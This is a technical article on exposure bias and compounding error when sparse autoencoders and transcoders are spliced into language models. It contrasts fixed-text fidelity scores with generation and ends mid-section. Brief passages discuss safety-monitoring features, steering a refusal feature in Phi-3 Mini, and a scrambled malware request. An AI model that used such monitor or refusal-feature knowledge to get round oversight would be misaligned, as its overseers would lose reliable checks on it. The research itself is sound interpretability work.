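# Exposure bias and compounding error when interpretable surrogates generate text

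## Surrogates, fixed text and free-running generation

Exposure bias, a term from research on text generation, is the mismatch that arises when a model trained on given contexts must continue its own output. A language model learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote, but in use it must continue text that it generated itself. An early mistake then becomes part of the context for every later prediction and may lead to more mistakes. Compounding error means that total error grows faster with sequence length than it would if the mistakes were isolated.

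The same mismatch can arise in interpretability research, which studies the computations inside trained neural networks. Researchers build surrogates, which are interpretable components trained to reproduce an activation or a layer's output in a language model (the original model). A spliced model is the original model with the outputs of one or more surrogates in place of the true activations. It still predicts text, but a person can inspect some of the components it runs on. Most checks of a spliced model use existing text. When the spliced model generates text, its own tokens become its context, and the surrogates may receive inputs unlike any in the check.

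### Predicting and generating tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. From the tokens so far, the context, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

$$P(w_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_{1:t-1})$$

To generate text, a program picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after a temperature setting has sharpened or flattened them. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, notes that greedy choices are only locally best, since a very probable word may follow a less probable one. Free-running generation is generation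 in which each new token becomes part of the context for the next, and a rollout is one piece of text generated this way.

The standard training method is teacher forcing, which Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026) describe in *Soft Teacher Forcing*. The model receives the entire text at once, and a causal mask blocks information from later positions, so the prediction at position *t* depends only on the given tokens before it. A single parallel pass, rather than a loop, yields a prediction at every position. Fixed-text evaluation scores a finished model in the same way, taking every context from the given text.

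### The residual stream and the MLP layers

Surrogates attach to particular places in a transformer, the usual architecture of language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and updates that vector layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. It is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer has attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which take their input from the stream and add their output back to it. Attention heads move information between positions, while the MLP works on each position separately.

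Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write layer *l* at position *t* as two additions:

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\big(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\big)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big)$$

The sum runs over attention heads *h*, and other positions enter only where the notation 1:*t* appears. After the last layer, a linear map and a normalising step (the softmax) turn the final vector into next-token probabilities. The vectors computed along the way are the model's activations.

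### Three kinds of surrogate

An MLP's neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Surrogates use many more units, called features or latents, and keep all but a few at zero for any one token. An encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder adds up one vector per active feature. The three main kinds of surrogate share this structure and, according to *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), differ only in their inputs and outputs.

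A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation *x* from itself. In the basic form given by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*,

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big) + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the squared distance between *x* and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on feature activity that keeps most features off. Gao and colleagues prefer TopK, which has no penalty and instead keeps the *k* largest values and zeroes the rest.

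A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Dunefsky and colleagues use

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}\big) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

A transcoder's formula is nearly the same as an SAE's, but *x* is the MLP's input and the training target is MLP(*x*). A transcoder can therefore replace the MLP, whereas an SAE on the MLP's output needs the MLP to run first. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) adds a direct linear term in *x*, which lowers the reconstruction error.

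In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature computed at one layer also contributes to the MLP outputs of later layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ as

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where the vector *a* at each layer holds the feature activations that the encoder computes from that layer's residual stream. The output at layer 10 is thus a sum of contributions from features at layers 1 to 10.

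None of these reconstructions is exact. Zhuo and colleagues compared cross-layer designs, and the best one left about 27% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained.

### Splicing

Splicing means replacing the true activation with the surrogate's output during a forward pass, then running the rest of the model as usual. Gao and colleagues replace the residual stream at one layer, while Dunefsky and colleagues swap one MLP for its transcoder. The spliced model's predictions show how much the surrogate's error matters downstream. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) distinguish reconstruction, which is how closely a surrogate matches the MLP's output, from replacement, which is how closely the whole spliced model matches the original model's predictions. The two measures can rank the same surrogates differently.

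When several layers are spliced, it matters where each surrogate gets its input. In clean-input replacement, every surrogate receives activations from an unaltered pass of the original model, while in sequential replacement, later surrogates receive activations that earlier ones have already changed. Some papers also call clean-input replacement "teacher forcing", which can be confusing because ordinary teacher forcing supplies given tokens at each position, not correct activations at each layer. A spliced model can use clean inputs without ordinary teacher forcing, or the reverse.

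The "replacement model" of Ameisen and colleagues is a case of sequential replacement. It replaces every MLP output with a cross-layer transcoder's reconstruction and leaves attention to run as usual. The transcoder was trained only on the original model's activations, so in the replacement model it receives inputs that Ameisen and colleagues call "off-distribution", and they note that errors can compound across layers. This compounding happens within the prediction of a single token and can occur even if error does not grow from token to token.

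Some surrogates cannot run sequentially as defined. The selection rule of Zhuo and colleagues ranks the features of all layers together for each token and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so it needs every layer's encoder output before it can determine the reconstruction at any layer. A clean pass provides these outputs, but in sequential replacement the first layer has to produce its output before the later layers' inputs exist.

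A surrogate can match the original model's activations exactly on a single prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a "local" replacement model that does this by freezing the original model's attention patterns and normalisation statistics on the prompt and adding an error correction at each layer. But the corrections come from the original model's own pass over that prompt, and each newly generated token would need another such pass. The match is therefore not evidence of how well surrogates would generate text on their own.

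### One sentence in both regimes

In this example, each word of the sentence "She poured the tea into a cup" is one token, and the probabilities are invented. After "into", the original model gives "a" a probability of 0.45 and "the" 0.40, while the spliced model gives "a" 0.40 and "the" 0.45. The two models agree on all other tokens.

In fixed-text evaluation there are two common ways to score this position. Per-token KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token distributions in the same context *c*. With *P* for the original model and *Q* for the spliced model,

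$$D(c) = \sum_{v} P(v \mid c)\,\ln\frac{P(v \mid c)}{Q(v \mid c)}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. Here the two differing tokens contribute 0.45 ln(0.45/0.40) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.45), or about 0.006 nats. Cross-entropy needs only the probability of the token that actually follows in the text, and equals minus its logarithm. The text continues with "a", so the original model's loss is 0.80 nats, the spliced model's is 0.92, and splicing has cost 0.12. Had the text continued with "the", the spliced model would have scored better than the original by the same amount. Gains and losses of this sort can cancel in an average over many positions. KL is never negative, so it has no such cancellation.

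The position is also a flip, meaning that the two models' most likely next tokens differ. Fixed-text evaluation supplies "a" regardless, so the flip doesn't affect what comes next. In greedy generation, the spliced model outputs "the", and its context is different from then on.

| Prediction | Context in fixed-text evaluation | Context in greedy generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She poured the tea into | She poured the tea into |
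| 2 | She poured the tea into a | She poured the tea into the |
| 3 | She poured the tea into a cup | She poured the tea into the sink |

The first departure is the first position where two greedy generations from the same prompt differ. Here it is the word after "into", and a disagreement of 0.006 nats has changed the tea's destination.

Two rollouts can share almost no words while per-token KL stays low along both, so different text does not by itself show that the surrogate's errors are compounding. If the spliced model continues "She poured the tea into the" with "sink", the original model might do the same when given that prefix. The spliced model would then match the original in a context that the original would not have reached by itself. Errors compound in the worrying sense only if the spliced model's deviations lead to contexts in which its further deviations are larger.

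### Two routes from an early error to a later token

An error at one position can reach later predictions through activations or through tokens.

The activation route works through attention. Splicing changes the vector at "tea", and attention heads in later layers use that vector to compute the prediction after "into", even if no token changes. Fixed-text evaluation already includes this effect when every position is spliced, because the prediction at position 200 depends on the 199 altered positions before it. A test that splices only the final position leaves the effect out.

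Because of the causal mask, running the spliced model over a text in one parallel pass gives the same activations as feeding it the same tokens one at a time, apart from rounding. Step-by-step operation adds no error of its own. (This assumes that the surrogate treats each token separately. Some SAEs select features across a whole training batch, and these, as Zhuo and colleagues explain, need a fixed threshold before they can run on a single input.)

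The surrogate can affect later positions through the token route only during generation. Each token the spliced model chooses enters the context and affects every layer at every later position, including the layers below the splice. This is the only difference between generation and evaluation on fixed text, and a score on fixed text cannot include it, however long the text is.

The number of spliced layers determines how a surrogate's inputs can change. Changes in a transformer travel only upwards through the layers, even when they cross from one position to another. A single spliced surrogate therefore always receives exactly the activation that the original model would have computed in the same context, and only a change of tokens can give it unfamiliar input. With several surrogates in sequential replacement, the upper ones also receive activations altered by the surrogates below them,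 both on fixed text and during generation.

Covariate shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. It can occur without any error by the model. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens in all their experiments, so a rollout of 500 tokens would take their autoencoders well beyond the context length used in training, even if every token were the one the original model would have chosen.

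### The correspondence with imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a learner to reproduce an expert's decisions. Its simplest method, behaviour cloning, is supervised learning on states that the expert visited. When the learner then acts for itself, it may reach states that were not in its training data. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) maps these ideas onto text generation term by term. The same mapping applies to spliced models, but with a different expert.

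| Imitation learning | Language generation (Arora and colleagues) | Spliced model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Context | Context |
| Action | Next token | Next token |
| Transition | Appending the token | Appending the token |
| Expert | Source of the training text | Original model |
| Learner | Language model | Spliced model |
| Cost of one step | KL from the expert | Per-token KL |

Both regimes then use the same cost and differ only in where the contexts come from:

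$$L_{\text{fixed}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{c_t \sim \text{given text}}\big[D(c_t)\big] \qquad\quad L_{\text{gen}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{c_t \sim \text{spliced model}}\big[D(c_t)\big]$$

Imitation learning theory bounds how far the generation loss can exceed the fixed-text loss. In the worst case, the gap grows as the square of the length *T*.

The imitation-learning framing does not fit surrogates perfectly. A surrogate learns to match activations, usually by squared error, and this objective does not refer to the next token. Arora and colleagues also assume that the expert produced the training corpus, but the corpora used for surrogates consist largely of text that the original model did not generate. Context can therefore come from three distinct sources, which are the corpus, the original model's rollouts and the spliced model's rollouts. A surrogate could do well on the corpus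 and worse on the original model's rollouts, even though those rollouts contain none of the surrogate's own errors.

Spliced models are easier to study in one respect, because their reference distribution is known. The exposure-bias literature takes human text as its reference, and the true probability of the next word in human writing is unknown. Arora and colleagues therefore used a fine-tuned GPT-2 as an approximate expert. For the same reason, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, first used a synthetic setting for one of their measures, with an existing model as the true distribution. For a spliced model, the reference is by definition the original model, which gives its full next-token distribution in any context, including contexts that only the spliced model would produce.

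However, the original model also drifts. *Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) treats exposure bias as the symptom and teacher forcing as the cause, if there is one. The original model was itself trained with teacher forcing. Wang and colleagues note that greedy and other deterministic decoding often produces repetitive, unnatural text from ordinary language models. If a spliced model starts to repeat itself after 300 tokens, the surrogate may be the cause, or the original model may do the same from the same prompt.

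## Which uses of a surrogate depend on how it generates

Exposure bias can arise only when a surrogate's error changes the text that the surrogate later reads. Researchers mostly use surrogates to explain single predictions, to read features from text, to steer a model while it generates, or to run a spliced model in place of the original. Reconstruction error feeds back in this way only in spliced models and in one form of steering.

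### Explaining one prediction on one prompt

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a language model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", an example from Ameisen and colleagues. A replacement model with cross-layer transcoders in place of every MLP may not produce that completion at all, since the best one matched the original's most likely token on only about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. Its correction at each layer ℓ and position is the difference between the MLP's output and the reconstruction in the original model's run on that prompt:

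$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$$

Adding these error terms as constants and freezing attention and normalisation makes every activation and output probability equal the original model's. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only on that input.

Freezing attention and normalisation also makes the computation easier to analyse, since the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own activation functions. The input to a feature *t*, before its activation function, is then a plain sum:

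$$h_t = \sum_{s} a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here *s* runs over earlier features, token embeddings and error terms, *a* is the activity of each source, and *w* is a weight fixed for this prompt. Each term in these sums is an edge of an attribution graph, which traces the prediction back to the words of the prompt.

There is a strong case that checks on fixed text suffice for this use. The context is given, the surrogates receive the original model's true activations, and nothing they compute becomes a token, so the explanation doesn't depend on how they would perform in their own rollouts. This holds even for a prediction 300 tokens into a response, because the original model writes the response and the researcher builds a new local replacement model with everything up to that point as the prompt.

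The exact match is weak evidence for the explanation, however, because error terms produce it for any surrogate. Even a transcoder that output zero everywhere would match, because the error terms would supply every MLP's entire output. The share of the graph that runs through features is more informative. Ameisen and colleagues compute a score for how much of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. In one example, it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder at each layer. When a request for malware was written with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the graph could not show what had led the model to refuse.

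Even a graph with small error terms can misrepresent the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues caution that their local replacement model may reach the same outputs as the original model by different means. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven steps through features for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed them all into features at layer 1. If the original model builds up its answer in stages, the shorter graph misrepresents how it works.

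Perturbation tests address this problem. The researcher suppresses or amplifies a feature, injects the changed output into the original model, and compares the effects with those the graph predicts. The test has to run in the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to an image generator, explains that a perturbation in the local replacement model agrees with the graph by definition, since the graph came from that model.

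One such test concerned the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The graph showed one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so the last digit changed and the tens digit survived. (Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, which is harder to account for.)

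Some of the agreement in these tests is nearly automatic, because freezing attention makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear with fixed weights. Indirect effects, where feature A excites B and B excites C, are more informative. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the graph's influence scores for pairs of features and the measured effects. They also applied identical perturbations to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies compounded over further layers. Long chains in a graph are therefore less trustworthy than short ones. A generation test would not detect this compounding any better, because it occurs across layers rather than tokens.

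### Reading features from text the original model wrote

An SAE can also serve as a measuring instrument. The original model reads or writes text, the encoder computes which features are active, and nobody uses the reconstruction. A monitor that watches a chatbot's replies for a certain feature works this way. The surrogate's errors can make the readings wrong, but they can't change the next token, so exposure bias can't arise. (If a program rewrites the text whenever the monitor raises an alarm, the readings do affect the context, and the loop is back.)

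Because of the causal mask, a saved transcript gives the same feature readings as live monitoring. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, rely on this to train monitors on finished text and run them while the model generates.

The risk here is corpus shift, which is covariate shift that comes from the choice of text. Many SAEs are trained on web pages and then applied to chats or to the transcripts of AI agents, which are full of commands and program output. These inputs are unfamiliar, but the surrogate did not cause them. If the surrogate would still receive exactly the same inputs with its decoder deleted, the problem is corpus shift rather than exposure bias.

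The shift is common in practice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained its SAE on pretraining documents run through the base version of GPT-4o, in contexts of 1,024 tokens, then used it on chat conversations in versions of the model that had received further training. Both the text and the model's weights therefore differed from those used to train the SAE.

Using a surrogate can also hurt performance when it generates no text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers built on SAE features with logistic regression on eight datasets of altered prompts. Some prompts were translated into another language, and others had cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The SAE classifiers often generalised worse.

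Average scores can hide errors that matter for studying a particular behavior, such as refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) took SAEs trained on a base Gemma model and continued training them on chat data. The two versions had similar losses on web text and on chat prompts, and the chat version was only slightly better on rollouts. But the chat version reconstructed the direction associated with refusing a request at a cosine similarity of 0.98, against 0.86 for the base version.

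Mallagundla and Patel tested how classifiers trained on another model's writing perform on the monitored model's own. They trained small classifiers on conversations from GPT-5.6 Luna to label each token with one of seven business topics, using SAE features of Google's Gemma 3 models. They then ran the classifiers on Gemma's own responses to test prompts and measured the share of tokens labelled with a topic the prompt had asked for. The share was between 90% and 98% when features were selected by their relation to the topics or afresh for each token.

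One selection rule that needs less compute, keeping the features with the largest total activation, did much worse on the 4-billion-parameter model. Its weakest classifier scored 96% on GPT-5.6 Luna's responses and 69% on Gemma's. The same type of classifier scored about 95% on the same Gemma responses when its features were chosen per token, so most of the drop must come from the features rather than from responses that strayed from the request. The gap between the two classifiers was only 5 points on labelled text from the training source but 25 points on Gemma's responses, even though no surrogate generated those responses.

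The remedy is to evaluate the surrogate on the kind of text it will read and, if necessary, train it on that kind of text too. How much this helps varies. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) studies a different reading tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Replacing web text with the studied model's own rollouts in one part of the training raised the benchmark score only from 0.244 to 0.274.

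### Steering or ablating features during generation

Steering changes a feature's activity during generation to change what the model writes. The steered tokens become context for later ones, so steering always creates a feedback loop. The implementation determines whether the surrogate's reconstruction error enters that loop.

The simplest method adds a multiple of the feature's decoder vector *d* to the activation and involves no reconstruction. *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark, uses it for its main SAE results. Another method, clamping, sets the feature to a chosen value α. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the steps. At each token, the SAE encodes the activation *x* into feature values *z* and reconstructs it, and the program stores the error *e*, the difference between *x* and the reconstruction. It then sets feature *f* to α, decodes again and adds *e* back.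 Because the decoder is linear, nearly everything cancels:

$$x' = \hat{x}(z_{\text{int}}) + e = x + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f$$

where the subscript "int" marks the feature values after the intervention. If the feature stood at 2 and the program clamps it to 10, the activation changes by 8 times the feature's vector and in no other way. Ablation is the case α = 0. Unlike the constants in a local replacement model, this error term is computed afresh at every token, so it stays correct as the text grows. A transcoder can be steered in the same way only if the original MLP runs alongside it to supply the true output.

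Other implementations pass on only the edited reconstruction. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) intervened in this way on models trained on artificial grammars. The same algebra then gives

$$x' = \hat{x}(z_{\text{int}}) = x + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f - e$$

If only the SAE's edited reconstruction is passed on, the activations at every token lose whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, in addition to changing by the intended edit. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet that explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. This error can affect each generated token and, through it, the tokens that follow. Adding the error back to the edited reconstruction prevents this.

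An easy way to check whether software adds the SAE's reconstruction error back is to generate text greedily with the SAE in place and no feature changed. If it does, the output should match the original model's text, up to rounding. If the output doesn't match, the software is dropping the error, and the fair baseline for a steered rollout is a rollout with the unedited reconstruction. The formal-language study measured something close to this baseline, the share of valid sequences that the models generated from unedited reconstructions, and found that it varied greatly with the SAE's training settings.

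Steering can still go wrong when the error is added back. The encoder can compute the wrong activation for the feature (if it wrongly outputs zero, ablation removes nothing), and the decoder vector may affect more than its label describes. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) clamped a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and kept the error term.

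| Phi-3 Mini | Refuses unsafe prompts (Wild Guard) | Maths problems (GSM8K) | Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58% | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 91% | 70.0% | 58.6% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96% | 35.6% | 36.0% |

The model did not refuse any of the benchmark questions, so over-refusal does not explain the lower accuracy. Reconstruction error cancels out, so it cannot explain the drop either. The edit itself lowered accuracy, and it did so about as much for multiple-choice answers as for worked solutions, so the drop does not seem to require long outputs.

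A steered model still needs to be tested while generating, because the altered text it writes may push its later output further from normal. In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Conmy and Nanda steered GPT-2 XL towards anger and counted successes in rollouts, but measured damage as the loss on fixed pretraining text. Together, these measurements show whether steering works and how much it harms predictions in ordinary contexts. They could miss damage that appears only after the model has written several angry paragraphs.

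### Running the spliced model in place of the original

The last use is to let the spliced model generate by itself, perhaps because someone wants a working model whose MLP computations all consist of inspectable features. Error terms don't help here. Computing a new one at every token would restore the original activations, so the result would be the original model again. Reusing error terms from an earlier prompt would apply corrections that were computed for different text.

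The surrogate's full error therefore feeds back into its input as it generates. Ameisen and colleagues note that a transcoder with zero error on its training data might still have learned a different function from the MLP's, and might fail badly on unfamiliar inputs. A spliced model can produce such inputs through its own mistakes. Corpus shift may also contribute to a poor rollout, so the test has to include text from both models to help identify the cause.

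| Use | Source of the context | Does reconstruction error feed back? | Check needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining one prediction | Given prompt, or text from the original model | No | Size of the error terms on that prompt; perturbation tests in the original model |
| Reading features | Users, documents or the original model | No | Accuracy of the readings on the kind of text to be monitored |
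| Steering by adding a vector, or by clamping with the error added back | Prompt and the steered model's own tokens | No, but the effects of the edit do | Rollouts scored for both the intended effect and damage |
| Steering with the reconstruction only | Prompt and the steered model's own tokens | Yes | The same, with unsteered reconstruction as the baseline, and a generation test of that baseline |
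| Running the spliced model | Prompt and the spliced model's own tokens | Yes | Fixed-text scores and a generation test against the original model |

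## What fidelity scores on fixed text measure

A surrogate's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the original model's activations or predictions. Researchers usually measure it on fixed text with one or more of five scores. Reconstruction error compares activations, while added cross-entropy, loss recovered, per-token KL and top-token agreement compare next-token predictions. A surrogate can score well on one and badly on another.

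### The five scores

Reconstruction error is the squared distance between the true activation *x* (for a transcoder, the true MLP output) and the surrogate's version of it. Activations differ in size between models and layers, so researchers usually divide by the error of always guessing the mean activation. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

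An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the surrogate does no better than predicting the mean. Some papers instead report variance explained, which is 1 − FVU.

The other four scores need a splice. Added cross-entropy is the rise in average loss on the tokens that actually follow in the text:

$$\Delta\text{CE} = \text{CE}_{\text{spliced}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}$$

Loss recovered expresses the same rise on a scale that runs from a ruined model at 0% to the original model at 100%. The ruined model is usually the original with the activation set to zero, which is called zero ablation:

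$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{spliced}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

Per-token KL is averaged over all positions. Top-token agreement is the share of positions where both models have the same most likely next token, so it equals one minus the flip rate.

In this invented example, the vocabulary has three tokens (a, b and c), each activation is two numbers, and the text gives four predictions to score. Probabilities are in the order a, b, c.

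| Position | True activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Original model | Spliced model | Next token | Change in loss | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 0 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | a | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 3) | (0, 2) | 1 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | b | −0.22 | 0.02 |
| 3 | (−3, 0) | (−2, 0) | 1 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.35, 0.40, 0.25 | b | +0.22 | 0.02 |
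| 4 | (0, −3) | (1, −3) | 1 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.30, 0.65, 0.05 | a | +1.10 | 0.86 |

The true activations have a mean of zero, and each is at a squared distance of 9 from it, so the FVU is 3/36, or 8%. Average loss rises from 0.52 to 0.79 nats, so the added cross-entropy is 0.27 nats. Mean KL is 0.23 nats. The top tokens agree only at positions 1 and 3, so agreement is 50%. If zero ablation leaves the model confidently wrong, with a loss of 6 nats, loss recovered is (6 − 0.79)/(6 − 0.52), or 95%.

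The changes in loss at positions 2 and 3 cancel, but both add to the KL. Reconstruction error weights all directions equally, and the squared error is the same at positions 2, 3 and 4. KL is about forty times as large at position 4 as at the other two, because the error there is in a direction that affects the layers above more strongly.

### Why 98% loss recovered can be a poor result

The 95% in the example depends heavily on the 6-nat baseline. Guessing uniformly among the three tokens gives a loss of 1.10 nats, and with that as the baseline, the same surrogate recovers only 53%.

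In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI spliced their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, into GPT-4 about five-sixths of the way up the network. It recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but the spliced model's loss was only as good as that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Both figures describe the same loss. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the lower layers have computed, which makes the baseline loss so high that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If zero ablation raised the loss by 10 nats per token, for instance, the unrecovered 1.8% would be 0.18 nats. Language models improve slowly with extra compute, so an increase of that size can cancel the gains from a large part of a training run.

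The compute comparison covers only average loss, and a spliced GPT-4 may not make the same mistakes as a smaller model. It is still more informative than loss recovered, which is useful mainly for comparing surrogates at the same splice point with the same baseline. Zeroing a single MLP output does much less damage than zeroing the residual stream, so the same percentage can correspond to very different losses at the two sites.

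### Top-token agreement and the choice of prompts

The best-known agreement figure comes from Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues used the largest, which had 10 million features, to replace every MLP in an 18-layer model (17 of the layers have one). The spliced model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Agreement rose with the number of features and was lower with separate transcoders at each layer.

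Ameisen and colleagues randomly sampled short prompts and their target tokens from the Pile, an open collection of text, excluding its books. They kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit removes trivial predictions, which probably lowers the match rate, because a small error rarely changes the top prediction when the original model gives it a 95% probability. Requiring the original model to be correct probably raises the match rate, because models tend to be less confident when they are wrong. The 50% match rate is therefore not an estimate of agreement on ordinary running text, which could be higher or lower.

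Agreement also ignores the margin by which one token beats another. In the worked example, positions 2 and 3 have almost the same KL, but the top token changes only at position 2. That change matters for greedy decoding. For sampling, KL is the better measure, because a change in the order of two nearly tied tokens hardly affects what the program is likely to write.

### What papers from 2026 report

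Four papers from 2026 illustrate current practice, though they don't survey the whole field. He, Wang and colleagues, in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, released SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Deshpande, in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a new training objective on GPT-2 small. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, examined existing SAEs for three models. Zhuo and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders.

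| Paper | Original model | Test text | Main fidelity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B and 4B | Held-out educational web pages (FineWeb-Edu), 1,024-token contexts | Added cross-entropy, variance explained |
| Deshpande | GPT-2 small | 2,048 new sequences of web text (FineWeb), 256 tokens each | FVU-type error, output KL, accuracy on one task |
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B, Llama-3-8B | English web text (C4) | Loss gap, output KL, top-token agreement |
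| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | Held-out mix of pretraining text, reasoning and instruction data | FVU, attribution-graph scores on 100 prompts |

All of these scores use fixed text, usually from the same source as the surrogate's training data. They are therefore good tests of whether training succeeded, but weaker tests of how the surrogate will do elsewhere. For example, He and colleagues study Qwen3 models that are instruction-tuned (further trained to answer requests), but they train and test their SAEs on educational web pages.

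The graph scores of Zhuo and colleagues measure how much of an explanation runs through features, not how closely a spliced model's predictions match the original model's. Their 100 prompts also passed a filter much like Anthropic's. The original model had to predict the next token correctly but with a probability below about 82%, and the token had to be rare and not already in the prompt.

Evaluations may also leave out tokens with unusually large activations. Zhuo and colleagues discard any token whose activation norm exceeds 20 times the batch average at some layer, both in training and in testing. Almost all are the first token of a sequence. Discarding them in training is reasonable because such outliers cause instability, but a spliced model that generates text has to process a first token in every rollout, and all later positions can attend to it.

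### What an average leaves out

A mean KL of 0.05 nats could come from 0.05 nats at every position or from 5 nats at one position in a hundred. In the worked example, position 4 accounts for 95% of the total. Spread-out and concentrated errors have very different consequences in generation, where one bad token stays in the context. Reporting the 99th percentile of KL, or the share of positions above a threshold, would distinguish them.

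Errors can vary greatly even between similar prompts. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal spliced an SAE into layer 24 of Llama-3-8B and gave the model two short logic puzzles of the same form. On a puzzle about a violinist, the original and spliced models both produced "silent", and the KL divergence was 0.01. On a puzzle about an enzyme, the original began the word "insoluble" but the spliced model produced "a", and the KL divergence was 1.47.

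Averages over layers hide variation too. Zhuo and colleagues report a mean FVU of about 28% for a transcoder that gives every layer the same number of active features. FVU was over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last layer.

#### A task that gets worse while average KL improves

A surrogate can also improve on general text while getting worse at a particular task. Deshpande trained pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small's residual stream after block 8. The two SAEs in each pair had the same starting weights and data order, and each had 16,384 latents with about 32 active per token. One minimised squared error alone. The other, the decoder-preserving SAE, had an extra loss term that penalises changes in what linear classifiers could read from the activation.

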